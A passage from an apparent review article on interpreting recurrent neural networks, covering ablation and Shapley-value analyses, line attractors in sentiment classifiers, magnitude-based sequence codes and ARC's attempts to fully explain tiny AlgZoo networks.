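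None of the networks that Dixit and colleagues analysed in this way was recurrent. One was a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, which they trained with and without a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50 per cent. Training therefore partly determines how local a network's computation is.

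Dixit and colleagues also analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a transformer that sends each piece of text to a few of its 256 sub-networks, called experts. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor. The estimates predicted the effect of removing groups on a separate set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic reduced accuracy from about 65 per cent to zero, whereas removing the 70 that contributed least lowered it by only 14 per cent. They did not report the separate analysis of pairs that could show which units depend on one another or overlap.

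Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single removals with Shapley values in a small network that plays the arcade game *Space Invaders*. An evolutionary algorithm designed the network's wiring. Unit 0 had a connection back to itself, so the network was recurrent in at least that respect. The network averaged 337 points a game, compared with 148 for random play.

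Removing unit 0 made little difference to the score. Cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal, even though removing the unit cuts that connection too. The Shapley analysis ranked unit 0 first and attributed most of its contribution to this self-connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the most critical connections allowed two units to inhibit themselves and each other. The self-connection may therefore restrain unit 0, in which case cutting it would let the unit disrupt the rest of the network, whereas removing the unit would not.

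The methods also gave different results for which units hindered play. Removing units one at a time showed two whose removal improved the score, but the Shapley analysis gave a negative value to a different unit. In a few pairs, removing the second unit restored performance that removing the first had damaged.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals are biased. They are misleading if someone infers that unit 0 does nothing, but the result is accurate, since the otherwise intact network does play about as well without the unit. The Shapley value gives unit 0 credit for what it does in many damaged networks, most of which never occur in normal play. Cutting single connections as well as single units exposed the problem here, without removing groups.

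Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, developed a version for networks that run through time, which estimates each unit's contribution at each moment. They found that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution, because later parts of the network transform the activity before it affects the output. A unit that stands out in a plot of activity may therefore contribute little to the output.

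### Removals in a chip that engineers understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings are known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Like a recurrent neural network, the chip carries stored values from one step to the next. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and tested whether the processor could still start each of three video games.

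Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games and not others, and some of these mattered for only one. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call one of these a *Donkey Kong* transistor, because it carries out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that happens to be essential for one game and not for another.

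Jonas and Kording expect that their removals would have been more informative if they had isolated a single operation, such as one repeated calculation. The grammatical tests of Lakretz and colleagues come closer to doing this. Removing larger groups would not by itself solve the problem. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling an entire graphics chip might roughly locate a function, but they deny that knowing where a function is amounts to understanding how it works.

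### Groups in recurrent networks

Amjad and colleagues summarise a 2019 experiment in which Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict linguistic properties from the units of LSTMs trained for language modelling and translation. They ranked the units by the weights the probe gave them. Some properties depended on a few units, and others were spread across many. Removing a given fraction of the top-ranked units harmed the labelling of words by grammatical class and by meaning more than removing the same fraction of low-ranked units did. Choosing a group by probe weights is imperfect, because if two units hold the same information, the probe may put nearly all its weight on one, and the other will rank too low.

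In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) chose groups of units by a measure that takes such copies into account. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 12 units, on two tasks. In one, the network had to store three yes-or-no facts and output them after a delay. In the other, it was shown a moving block and later had to output the block's size, direction and brightness.

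A group's relay information is the information that connects the input to the correct answer and is present in that group of units but not in the remaining units. The search starts with all 12 units in the group, drops the one whose loss reduces the relay information least, and repeats until one is left. This takes 77 comparisons, whereas 12 units have 4,096 possible groups.

Suppose two units each hold a copy of the same fact and no other unit holds it. Neither unit alone has any relay information, because the other still holds the fact, but the pair has all of it. The procedure will drop the ten irrelevant units first and keep the pair until the end.

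Hintze and colleagues then set groups of units to zero at the step after all the information had arrived. Zeroing a group that relayed one fact generally affected the network's answer about that fact more than its answers about the other two. This held for all three architectures and both tasks, averaged over 20 networks each. The facts were usually spread over several units, and individual units often held information about more than one fact.

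The results also show that the right group to remove can change from step to step, because information can move between units. In GRUs and LSTMs, the information settled into particular units after about three steps. In plain recurrent networks, it tended to move from unit to unit at every step, particularly if the network had learned to answer after a fixed delay. Training with variable delays made it move less.

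These networks were tiny and stored only a few binary facts. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be hard to scale to extremely large networks. Estimating the information that hundreds of units hold jointly would require far more data, because the number of possible joint states grows quickly with the number of units.

### Random groups and missed groups

Removing a large group of units can do damage simply because the group is large, so experimenters need to compare it with removing random groups of the same size. Lakretz and colleagues did this for the ten short-range units. If removing the chosen group does more damage than removing each of 99 random groups, the probability of that happening by chance is one in a hundred. The random groups should come from the same layer, because the importance of units can differ greatly between layers. A stricter test also matches the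 groups for typical activity or the size of their outgoing weights, because removing strongly connected units may do more damage whatever information they hold.

Comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom, as Dalvi and colleagues and Dixit and colleagues did, is a weaker test than comparing it with random removal. The lowest-ranked units may do almost nothing, so even a poor ranking can pass. Random removal exposed the fault in ranking units across layers, because it did less damage than removing the units ranked least informative. Hintze and colleagues compared their ordering with random orders for plots of the hidden state but not for knockouts. Their measurements of the other facts partly make up for this, since they show that removing a group did not harm every answer equally.

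Random groups are a good control but a poor way to search for redundancy. If two of a layer's 650 units are copies of each other, a random group of ten contains both about once in 4,700 draws. A random half of the layer contains both about a quarter of the time, but removing half the layer will probably do so much other damage that the effect of losing the pair is hard to detect.

Choosing the units that have the largest effects when removed alone does not solve this, because a unit with a perfect copy has no effect when removed alone. Scoring units by the information they hold finds the copies but can miss units that work only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units where the answer is "yes" exactly when one is on and the other is off. If all four combinations are equally common, neither unit alone gives any information about the answer, but together they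 determine it. Scoring each unit separately would therefore miss both, although removing either one would show that it matters.

Shapley values assign credit in both cases, because the sampled orders include many in which one of the two units is already missing. They do not identify which units belong together, and estimating them takes a lot of computation. Researchers can choose a group from other evidence and then test it, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the output weights of the short-range units. That evidence may be incomplete, since output weights do not reveal units that act only through other units. Finding every redundant set in a network of hundreds of units remains unsolved, because there are too many possible groups to test.

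## Analysis of the whole hidden state: how many dimensions carry the information

If the information lies along a few directions that researchers can find from the whole hidden state, they do not have to search through groups of units. Knockouts can implicate many units even when the network's solution has few dimensions, as with the hundred units that shared one signal. To count dimensions, researchers measure how much the hidden state varies along each direction, what a probe can read from that direction, or what happens when they change the state along it. These measures sometimes give different counts for the same network.

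### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis starts from a large sample of hidden states, taken from many inputs and time steps. The researcher subtracts the average state and finds the direction along which the states vary most. The next component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In matrix terms, the components are the eigenvectors of

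C = average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Each eigenvalue of C is the variance along its component. If the top three eigenvalues make up 90 per cent of the total, a three-dimensional plot shows 90 per cent of the variance, though not necessarily 90 per cent of what the network uses.

In ARC's two-number network, the hidden state after the first step has two principal components for Gaussian inputs. The difference between the two units accounts for 73 per cent of the variance, and their sum accounts for 27 per cent. The recurrent weights discard the sum, so the network uses only one dimension, although counting by variance would give two.

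### Fixed-point analysis

Principal components describe where the hidden state goes, but not why it goes there or how long it stays. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) introduced the standard method for studying both questions in trained recurrent networks. The method treats the network as a function F that maps each hidden state to the next, and looks for states that F leaves unchanged.

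With zero input, a fixed point h* satisfies F(h*, 0) = h*. The researcher finds such points numerically by starting from a state that the network has visited and adjusting it to reduce the squared distance between h and F(h, 0). Repeating this from many starting states gives a map of the places where the network can rest. Near each fixed point, a linear formula approximates the update:

F(h* + Δh, x) ≈ h* + J Δh + K x

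Here J contains the derivatives of the new hidden state with respect to the old one, and K contains its derivatives with respect to the input. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. After k steps without input, a displacement along that direction is multiplied by λ^k. The displacement decays if |λ| is below 1, persists unchanged if λ equals 1, and grows if |λ| is above 1. The time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, is the number of steps in which a decaying displacement falls to about 37 per cent of its original size.

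Suppose that each of two units keeps three quarters of its own value at every step and adds a quarter of the other's. An equal change to both units persists (eigenvalue 1), while a difference between them halves at each step (eigenvalue 0.5). If an input pushes the state to (2, 0), it moves to (1.5, 0.5), then (1.25, 0.75), and settles at (1, 1). Every state in which the two units have equal values is a fixed point, and together these states form a line. This line is called a line attractor because nearby states return to it, and the network can store any number as a position along it.

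Removing one unit from a line attractor does damage that grows with time. In a version with a hundred units, each unit's new value is half its old value plus half the average of all hundred. Setting one unit to zero throughout lowers the top eigenvalue from 1 to 0.995, so the stored number shrinks by half a per cent per step and 42 per cent of it is left after 175 steps. Knocking out each unit in turn would again produce a hundred equal effects, which would not reveal that the number is stored along a line.

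Fixed-point analysis can also miss a memory. With zero input, the two-number network moves from (5, 0) to (0, 5) and back indefinitely, so it retains the 5, but its only fixed point is (0, 0). A researcher would have to look for states that the network returns to after two steps.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and another gated design on each of three datasets: Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, individual units looked inscrutable when plotted over time.

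The whole hidden state was much simpler. Over 1,000 test reviews, the top two or three components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. In an untrained network, the states for the same reviews filled many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality came from training. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay close to a single curve running in the direction of the readout weights. When they started the network from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

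At these fixed points, displacements in most directions faded quickly. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, a word at the beginning keeps about 84 per cent of its effect along the slowest direction and about 17 per cent along the next two.

For each eigenvalue of J, the left eigenvector determines how much of an input the network stores along the right eigenvector. For the slowest direction, positive and negative words had projections of opposite sign on the left eigenvector, and neutral words had projections near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly count positive and negative words and store the running score as a position on that line.

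This explains more than a plot of principal components alone, because it includes a mechanism for writing to the memory, keeping it and reading it out. It is still approximate, since a single step of the linearised LSTM differed from the real one by about 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM, so the task needs little beyond linear addition.

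The accuracy figures support that reading. On IMDB, a bag-of-words model, which adds a fixed weight for each word, scored 88.53 per cent and beat all four recurrent networks. On Yelp it scored 93.37 per cent, compared with 95.05 for the LSTM and 95.84 for the GRU. A network that does no better than adding up word weights has little need for many dimensions.

The number of dimensions also depends on the number of possible answers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises earlier findings that networks which sort text into N classes accumulate evidence in N − 1 dimensions. Only differences between the class scores affect the choice, and N scores have N − 1 independent differences. Sorting text into two sentiments therefore takes one dimension, and sorting it into ten topics would take nine.

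### Negation outside the main components

The linearised network adds up each word's effect independently, so it cannot capture how "not" changes the effect of "bad" in "not bad". The gated networks, however, were more accurate on Yelp reviews than a bag-of-words model, which only counts words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of each review lowered the networks' accuracy by about 4 per cent, to roughly the level of the bag-of-words model, which shows that the networks were using word order.

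They first trained a GRU on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the next four. Ordinary words moved the hidden state along the line attractor. "Extremely" moved it off the line for one step and "not" for four steps, to places where an ordinary word had a different effect on the readout than it did on the line.

This suggested a way to find such words in the GRU trained on Yelp. The researchers measured how much reading each of the 10,000 most common words changed K, the network's sensitivity to the next input. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". These words displaced the hidden state mostly within one plane, which accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variation among the displacements. Negating words were on one side of the plane and intensifying words on the other. The displacements decayed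 with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words in the plane's two directions.

The top two principal components of the network's overall activity did not contain this plane. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found it only because they looked for changes in the network's response to words. A researcher who kept only those two components would have discarded the mechanism for negation.

Removing the hidden state's component in the plane at every time step disrupted the handling of context but left the adding up of words intact, as predicted. A related experiment examined the GRU's starting state, which lies partly in the same plane and gives extra weight to the opening words of a review. Removing that part of the starting state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 per cent, or 68 reviews. Removing a random plane as a control had no effect, so the drop, though small, was specific to the original plane.

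Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also added the mechanism to the bag-of-words model. They let 400 modifying words, and the beginning and end of the review, alter the weights of nearby words, with an effect that faded with distance. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, which closed about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU. A simpler model that recovers most of the performance is stronger evidence of understanding than a knockout, because building it requires specifying what the removed part did.

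### Variance, connections and output

The largest components of activity may have no effect on the output. Suppose one unit holds 10u + s and another holds 10u − s, where u and s are independent and each is +1 or −1. The readout takes half the difference between the units, which is s. Removing the sum of the units leaves the output unchanged, even though the sum accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. Removing the difference, which accounts for the other 1 per cent, reduces the output to zero.

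*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* uses trained networks to study what determines how closely activity relates to output. The largest components of activity drive the output in aligned dynamics but need not in oblique dynamics. The paper lists several reasons why brain activity might be unrelated to current behaviour. An animal may be preparing a movement in directions that do not affect the motor readout, or the activity may reflect the wiring, the process of learning, or the need to keep the system stable. Some of these reasons could also apply to an artificial network. A direction that the readout never uses is still useful if it keeps later steps stable, but removing it at one step and measuring the output at that same step would not detect this effect.

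In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues looked for the important dimensions in the weights instead of the activity. An operative dimension is the direction whose removal from the recurrent weight matrix W would most change how the recurrent connections move the hidden state in the region that matters for the task. Repeating the search gives a ranked list of directions. In plain networks trained on several tasks from neuroscience, they found that W appeared high-dimensional but contained a low-dimensional subspace that mattered for the network's function.

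Applying the same idea to the two-number network correctly gives one operative dimension, whereas the principal components gave two. Removing the difference between the units from the recurrent matrix reduces the matrix to zero, while removing their sum leaves it unchanged. A large change in how the state moves may not change the network's answer much, so operative dimensions also need to be tested for their effect on performance.

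Low-rank networks show how simple dynamics can coexist with units that look complicated. A matrix of rank one has the form m nᵀ, where m and n are vectors with one entry per unit. Multiplying the network's activity by this matrix combines the activity into a single number, using the weights in n, and gives each unit an input equal to that number times its entry in m. If the entries of m are irregular, the units' responses will also look irregular, although they all depend on the same number. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose connections are the sum of a random part and a low-rank part. They showed that the dynamics are low-dimensional and that researchers can infer them directly from the connections. The range of possible computations grew quickly as they added dimensions to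 the low-rank part.

*Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) derives a related result theoretically. Structure in the connections can strongly affect the activity of the whole network, including how many dimensions that activity has, even when it is undetectable in the activity of single units, so plotting more units one at a time would not reveal it.

### Tokens stored by magnitude

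All these methods look for information in particular directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks in which looking in particular directions is not enough to find the information. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, the network received each symbol it had just produced as its next input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, those with 64 units repeated 97 per cent, and larger ones repeated practically all of them.

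The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions in the hidden state. To test this, they ran a trained network on two sequences and copied the values along one position's directions from the first run into the second. If the hypothesis were right, the network would then repeat the second sequence with only the token at that position changed. They found the best directions by training, keeping the GRU's weights fixed. They then tried the same method with directions for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

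Both hypotheses failed for the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues then plotted the gates that control how much of each new input enters the hidden state. In a 1,024-unit network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, so each group of units kept the token that arrived just before its gates closed. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together. This suggested that the network stores every token in the same directions, with a smaller magnitude for each later position.

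A simplified version of this code shows how it works. Let a, b and c be vectors for three tokens, and let each token enter the memory at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The sequence a, b, a gives

h = a + 0.4b + 0.16a = 1.16a + 0.4b

The strongest token is a, so the network outputs a. It then receives a as input and subtracts it, which leaves 0.16a + 0.4b. Now b is strongest, so the network outputs b and subtracts 0.4b, leaving only the final a. The unit described earlier, which stored several nouns at different scales, works on the same principle, but it stores the most recent noun at the largest scale.

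Removing a unit from this memory alters every token that has a nonzero entry for that unit, at every position. Removing the direction a erases the first and third tokens together. Neither method can remove the third token alone, because it differs from the first only in magnitude. To replace the third token with c, an experimenter has to add 0.16(c − a), which gives a + 0.4b + 0.16c.

Csordás and colleagues tested the real networks with an intervention of this form. They learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then added the scaled difference between the new token's vector and the old one's. The table gives the percentage of interventions after which the network repeated the whole altered sequence correctly, averaged over five networks of each size.

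| What the intervention changes | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Token vector scaled by position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The magnitude-based intervention is the only one that works on the two smallest network sizes. When the researchers prevented the scale from varying in the right way with position, the intervention's success rate in the 64-unit networks fell from 87 to 21 per cent. This drop makes it less likely that the intervention works only because it is flexible enough to produce the desired output without matching the mechanism.

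The same intervention also works on the largest networks, where intervening on separate directions works at least about as well. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the first intervention can imitate these networks' gates, because the gates also close in order. Its success therefore does not prove that a network has only the corresponding kind of code, so the gate plots and rival interventions are also needed.

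The usual probes, which decode every position at once, would have been misleading about the small networks. A linear probe recovered the full sequence from the final hidden state of the 64-unit networks only 1 per cent of the time, and a non-linear one 4 per cent. A probe that removed tokens one by one, strongest first, succeeded 97 per cent of the time, so the information was all present.

How the network produces its output also affects the code. GRUs trained without their own output as input could not remove tokens in this way. Those with 128 units or more used separate directions for each position, and those with 64 used directions for pairs of neighbouring positions. Magnitude codes suit a memory that the network empties in a fixed order, but Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that these codes cannot provide access to arbitrary positions. The researchers have shown magnitude codes only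 in small GRUs on this task.

### Networks that switch state at random

A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing different symbols. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain recurrent networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as such models. The networks received random noise at every step. The main analyses cover networks with 150 units.

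Without noise, every network settled at a single fixed point. It did not have a separate fixed point for each hidden state, with noise moving it between them. With noise, its state travelled round a loop, which is visible in a plot of the top two principal components for models whose states form a chain. The state moved slowly through regions that each favoured a different output, and crossed quickly between them. More noise made the loop larger. Linearising around the fixed point could not explain this behaviour, because the network computes while noise is pushing it away from that point.

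Chains with more hidden states did not produce more slow regions. The networks represented the finer distinctions by changing the angle between the readout directions and the plane of the loop. When any hidden state could follow any other, networks developed several loops joining different pairs of slow regions, and plotting them required three components.

Torre and colleagues then looked for the units responsible for the crossings. In the network trained on a two-state model, two groups of three units had a distinctive pattern. The input to each unit's ReLU was strongly negative while the network lingered in a state, close to zero just before a crossing, when a little noise could switch the unit on, and positive during the crossing. They call these six units "kick neurons". Through their recurrent weights, the units in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger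 populations, totalling about 70 units, accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons.

Silencing the kick neurons for one direction of crossing trapped the network in its current slow region. Removing the noise drive that reaches them through the associated larger population had the same effect, even though the kick neurons were intact. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the other region. Altering units outside the noise-accumulating populations did not disrupt the switching.

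The hidden state follows a low-dimensional loop. Six of the 150 units trigger the crossings, but many more determine when those six fire, so the code for switching is partly local and partly distributed. The analysis of the whole state showed where crossings begin, and the plots of units showed which ones change there, so the researchers knew which groups to silence. They silenced the kick neurons only in groups, so it remains unclear whether a single one would be enough to start a crossing. Torre and colleagues note that the models they imitated were simple, with symmetrical patterns of transitions and only two or three kinds of output.

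### Whether networks trained on the same task agree

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors across four architectures and three collections of reviews, which is good evidence that the mechanism is common. They analysed the best network for each combination, so their comparison is better evidence that the mechanism holds across architectures and data than across repeated training with different random weights. One exception was a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, which had an unstable oscillation.

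Networks with similar line attractors can still differ in the rest of their mechanism, so comparing only the line attractors can make them look more alike than they are. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found a plane for negation and emphasis words in gated networks but no clear one in the plain network, which could not handle these words correctly. They suspect the plain network failed because it was harder to train, since it could in principle implement the same mechanism.

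In the repeat experiment, the kind of code that networks used for the same task varied with their size but not with their random starting weights. The magnitude intervention had similar success across the five 64-unit networks, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and intervening on separate directions failed in all five. Networks with 1,024 units consistently had separate directions.

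Whether two solutions count as the same also depends on the level of description. In *Automata in Space*, Llarena (2024) studied very small recurrent networks on tasks such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A two-state machine can do this by changing state at every 1 and keeping the same state at every 0, and the networks' hidden states followed the same transitions. Two networks could place "odd" and "even" at different points in the hidden space and still carry out the same algorithm. Llarena concludes that a complete explanation of these networks does not need a meaning for each unit or dimension. This is reasonable for a two-state task but harder to apply when the hidden state holds a continuous score or a long sequence.

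### Few dimensions, by which measure

The number of dimensions over which a recurrent network spreads its solution depends on the task, the size of the network and the method of counting. The evidence does not support a general claim that this number is large.

| Task | What researchers found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up sentiment | A line, with two or three components holding about 90% of the variance | Variance and linearised dynamics |
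| Negation and emphasis | A plane outside the top two components | Removing the plane |
| Repeating a sequence, 512 units or more | Separate directions for each position | Exchanging directions between runs, and linear probes |
| Repeating a sequence, 64 units or fewer | The same directions for every position, at different magnitudes | Adding scaled token vectors, although linear probes failed |
| Imitating a two-state hidden Markov model | A loop visible in two components | Plots for the loop, and silencing for the units that drive it |

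The tasks with a clear low-dimensional solution required the network to keep one running score or to switch between a few outputs. Repeating a sequence requires the network to store up to nine unrelated tokens, and the larger networks used separate directions for each position. The small networks used magnitude to reduce the number of directions they needed, so counting directions would understate how much information they store.

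Variance is the weakest of the three measures for explaining behaviour, because it can include directions that the network does not use and omit low-variance ones that affect its output. A probe can fail to decode information that the network uses. Changing the hidden state tests what the network uses, but only for the kind of encoding the experimenter thought to try. For example, removing a plane identified the mechanism for negation, but removing no single plane would have isolated a single token in the 64-unit GRUs.

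## Attempts to explain small recurrent networks completely

Size does not seem to be the main obstacle to explaining recurrent networks, because even a network with a few hundred weights, few enough for one person to read, can be hard to explain. ARC has tried to explain the trained networks in AlgZoo, its collection of tiny models. It believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 weights, but it has failed to fully understand one with 432.

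AlgZoo, which ARC published in January 2026, contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and must output the position of the second-largest. These networks use the plain update with ReLU, so a network with d units that reads n numbers has d weights in U, d² in W and nd in V. ARC argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

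### A numerical test for explanations

ARC proposes a numerical test of whether someone understands a network. An explanation of why the network performs well should yield a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which is one deduced from the weights without running the network on samples. The accuracies calculated earlier for the two-number network, as shares of a circle, were mechanistic estimates.

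ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, although a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would include the hundred known outputs but keep 0 as the estimate for all the others, unless the network's structure gave a reason to change it. The rule also applies inside the network, so one may not assume that two units are correlated in general because they are correlated in a hundred runs.

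By this rule, neither visualisation nor ablation can complete an explanation, because both involve generalising from runs of the network on examples. They can still help researchers decide what to look for in the weights.

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. Someone who knows only that a network has to choose between ten positions can estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

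One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. The 432-weight network is right on 95.3 per cent of sequences. Estimating this accuracy from N random sequences gives a mean squared error of 0.953 × 0.047 / N, so the typical error is 2.1 percentage points with 100 sequences and 0.21 points with 10,000. Each run takes about 2,600 multiplications, so a mechanistic method limited to 260,000 multiplications has to come within about 2.1 points to match sampling. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure.

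The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of the network's success is still a coincidence. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2^k counts as k bits, so a check with an even chance of passing counts as one. The total includes the surprising facts that the explanation relies on and any surprise that remains once the explanation is known. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. This threshold allows for the surprise that comes from training, which is a search for unusual weights.

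Simply testing a two-number network on 1,000 pairs would be a poor explanation by this measure. If each answer had an even chance of being right, 1,000 right answers would add up to 1,000 bits, and every other pair would remain unexplained.

### Ten weights

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two units and reads two numbers. It has the same design as the hand-built network, but its ten weights come from training, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

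ARC first rescales the units so that U becomes (+1, −1). This leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing the outgoing weights by that number cancels the change. The rows of W are then (−α, β) and (γ, −δ), where α and δ are between 0 and 1, and β and γ are at least 1. In the hand-built network, all four equal 1.

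Call the inputs p and q again, and suppose that p is positive. After the second step the first unit holds ReLU(q − αp) and the second holds ReLU(γp − q). If q is below αp, only the second unit is active, and the network correctly picks the second position. If q is above γp, only the first unit is active, and the network correctly picks the first. Between αp and γp both units are active, and the difference between the two scores is proportional to

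kp − q

where k is a weighted average of α and γ, with weights that come from the readout. The network is always right in this range only if k is exactly 1. Training did not make α or γ equal to 1, but it balanced them so that k is within about one part in 2,048 of 1. The same happens with β and δ when p is negative. The errors therefore lie in two thin wedges beside the line p = q, which make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the circle, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

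A knockout could not have revealed this balance, because it removes one of the two terms. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas measuring such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
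| Which input has the larger coefficient in each of the four regions with one active unit | 4 |
| That the coefficients are almost equal in the two regions with both units active | 22 |

The four comparisons in the third row follow from those in the second, because the ratio of the coefficients in each region is one entry of W. A stricter count would therefore be about 36 bits, which would not change the conclusion. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. It therefore regards the network as fully understood.

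This method checks every region in which the network behaves linearly. There are only six here, but the number can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. In the 432-weight network, 16 units can each be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 patterns, or about 10^48. Most of these patterns can never occur, but checking the rest one by one would still take far too long and require more bits than the weights contain.

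### Thirty-two weights

The next network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC credits the detailed analysis to notes by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton. Checking every region was already too clumsy to be an adequate explanation, so Robinson and Hilton used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar regions together.

Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. The estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but says this is less clear than for the smaller one. The analysis also helped the researchers build an improved version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

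### 432 weights

The network that defeated ARC has 16 units and reads ten numbers. ARC looked for groups of units that receive almost no input from the rest of the network, and found that units 2 and 4 form one. With x(t) for the number that arrives at step t, and rounding the weights to whole numbers, ARC's analysis gives these updates:

u2(t+1) = ReLU(u2(t) + u4(t))

u4(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − u2(t) − u4(t))

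Let M(t) be the largest of the first t numbers, or zero if they are all negative. Units 2 and 4 both start at zero, so their sum starts at M(0) = 0. Suppose the sum equals M(t) at some step. Unit 2 then becomes M(t), and unit 4 becomes ReLU(x(t) − M(t)), which is the amount by which the new number exceeds the old maximum, or zero if it doesn't. Their new sum is M(t+1), so the sum equals the running maximum M at every step.

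Unit 2 therefore holds the running maximum one step late, and unit 4 holds the latest increase. The current maximum is their sum, so neither unit represents it alone. A plot of unit 2 would look like a staircase, and a plot of unit 4 would show a spike at each new maximum.

The formula also gives an estimate of how often unit 4 is active after the last step, without running the network. The unit is active only if the tenth number is the largest and is positive. The tenth number is the largest on a tenth of sequences, and the largest of ten is almost always positive, so unit 4 should be active just under 10 per cent of the time. Rounding the weights introduces some error into this estimate.

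Units 7 and 6 use the running maximum:

u7(t+1) = ReLU(u2(t) + u4(t) − x(t))

u6(t+1) = ReLU(u2(t) − x(t))

Unit 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same, but because unit 2 is one step late, its maximum leaves out the number before the latest one. Unit 1 combines all four:

u1(t+1) = ReLU(u2(t) + u4(t) + u6(t) − u7(t) − x(t))

The sum of units 2 and 4 is the running maximum. Adding unit 6 and subtracting unit 7 changes this to the maximum of all the numbers so far except one. By the time unit 1 has been updated, another number has arrived, so unit 1's maximum leaves out the number two places before the latest.

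With the inputs 2, 5, 3 and 1, the five units take these values:

| Number just read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

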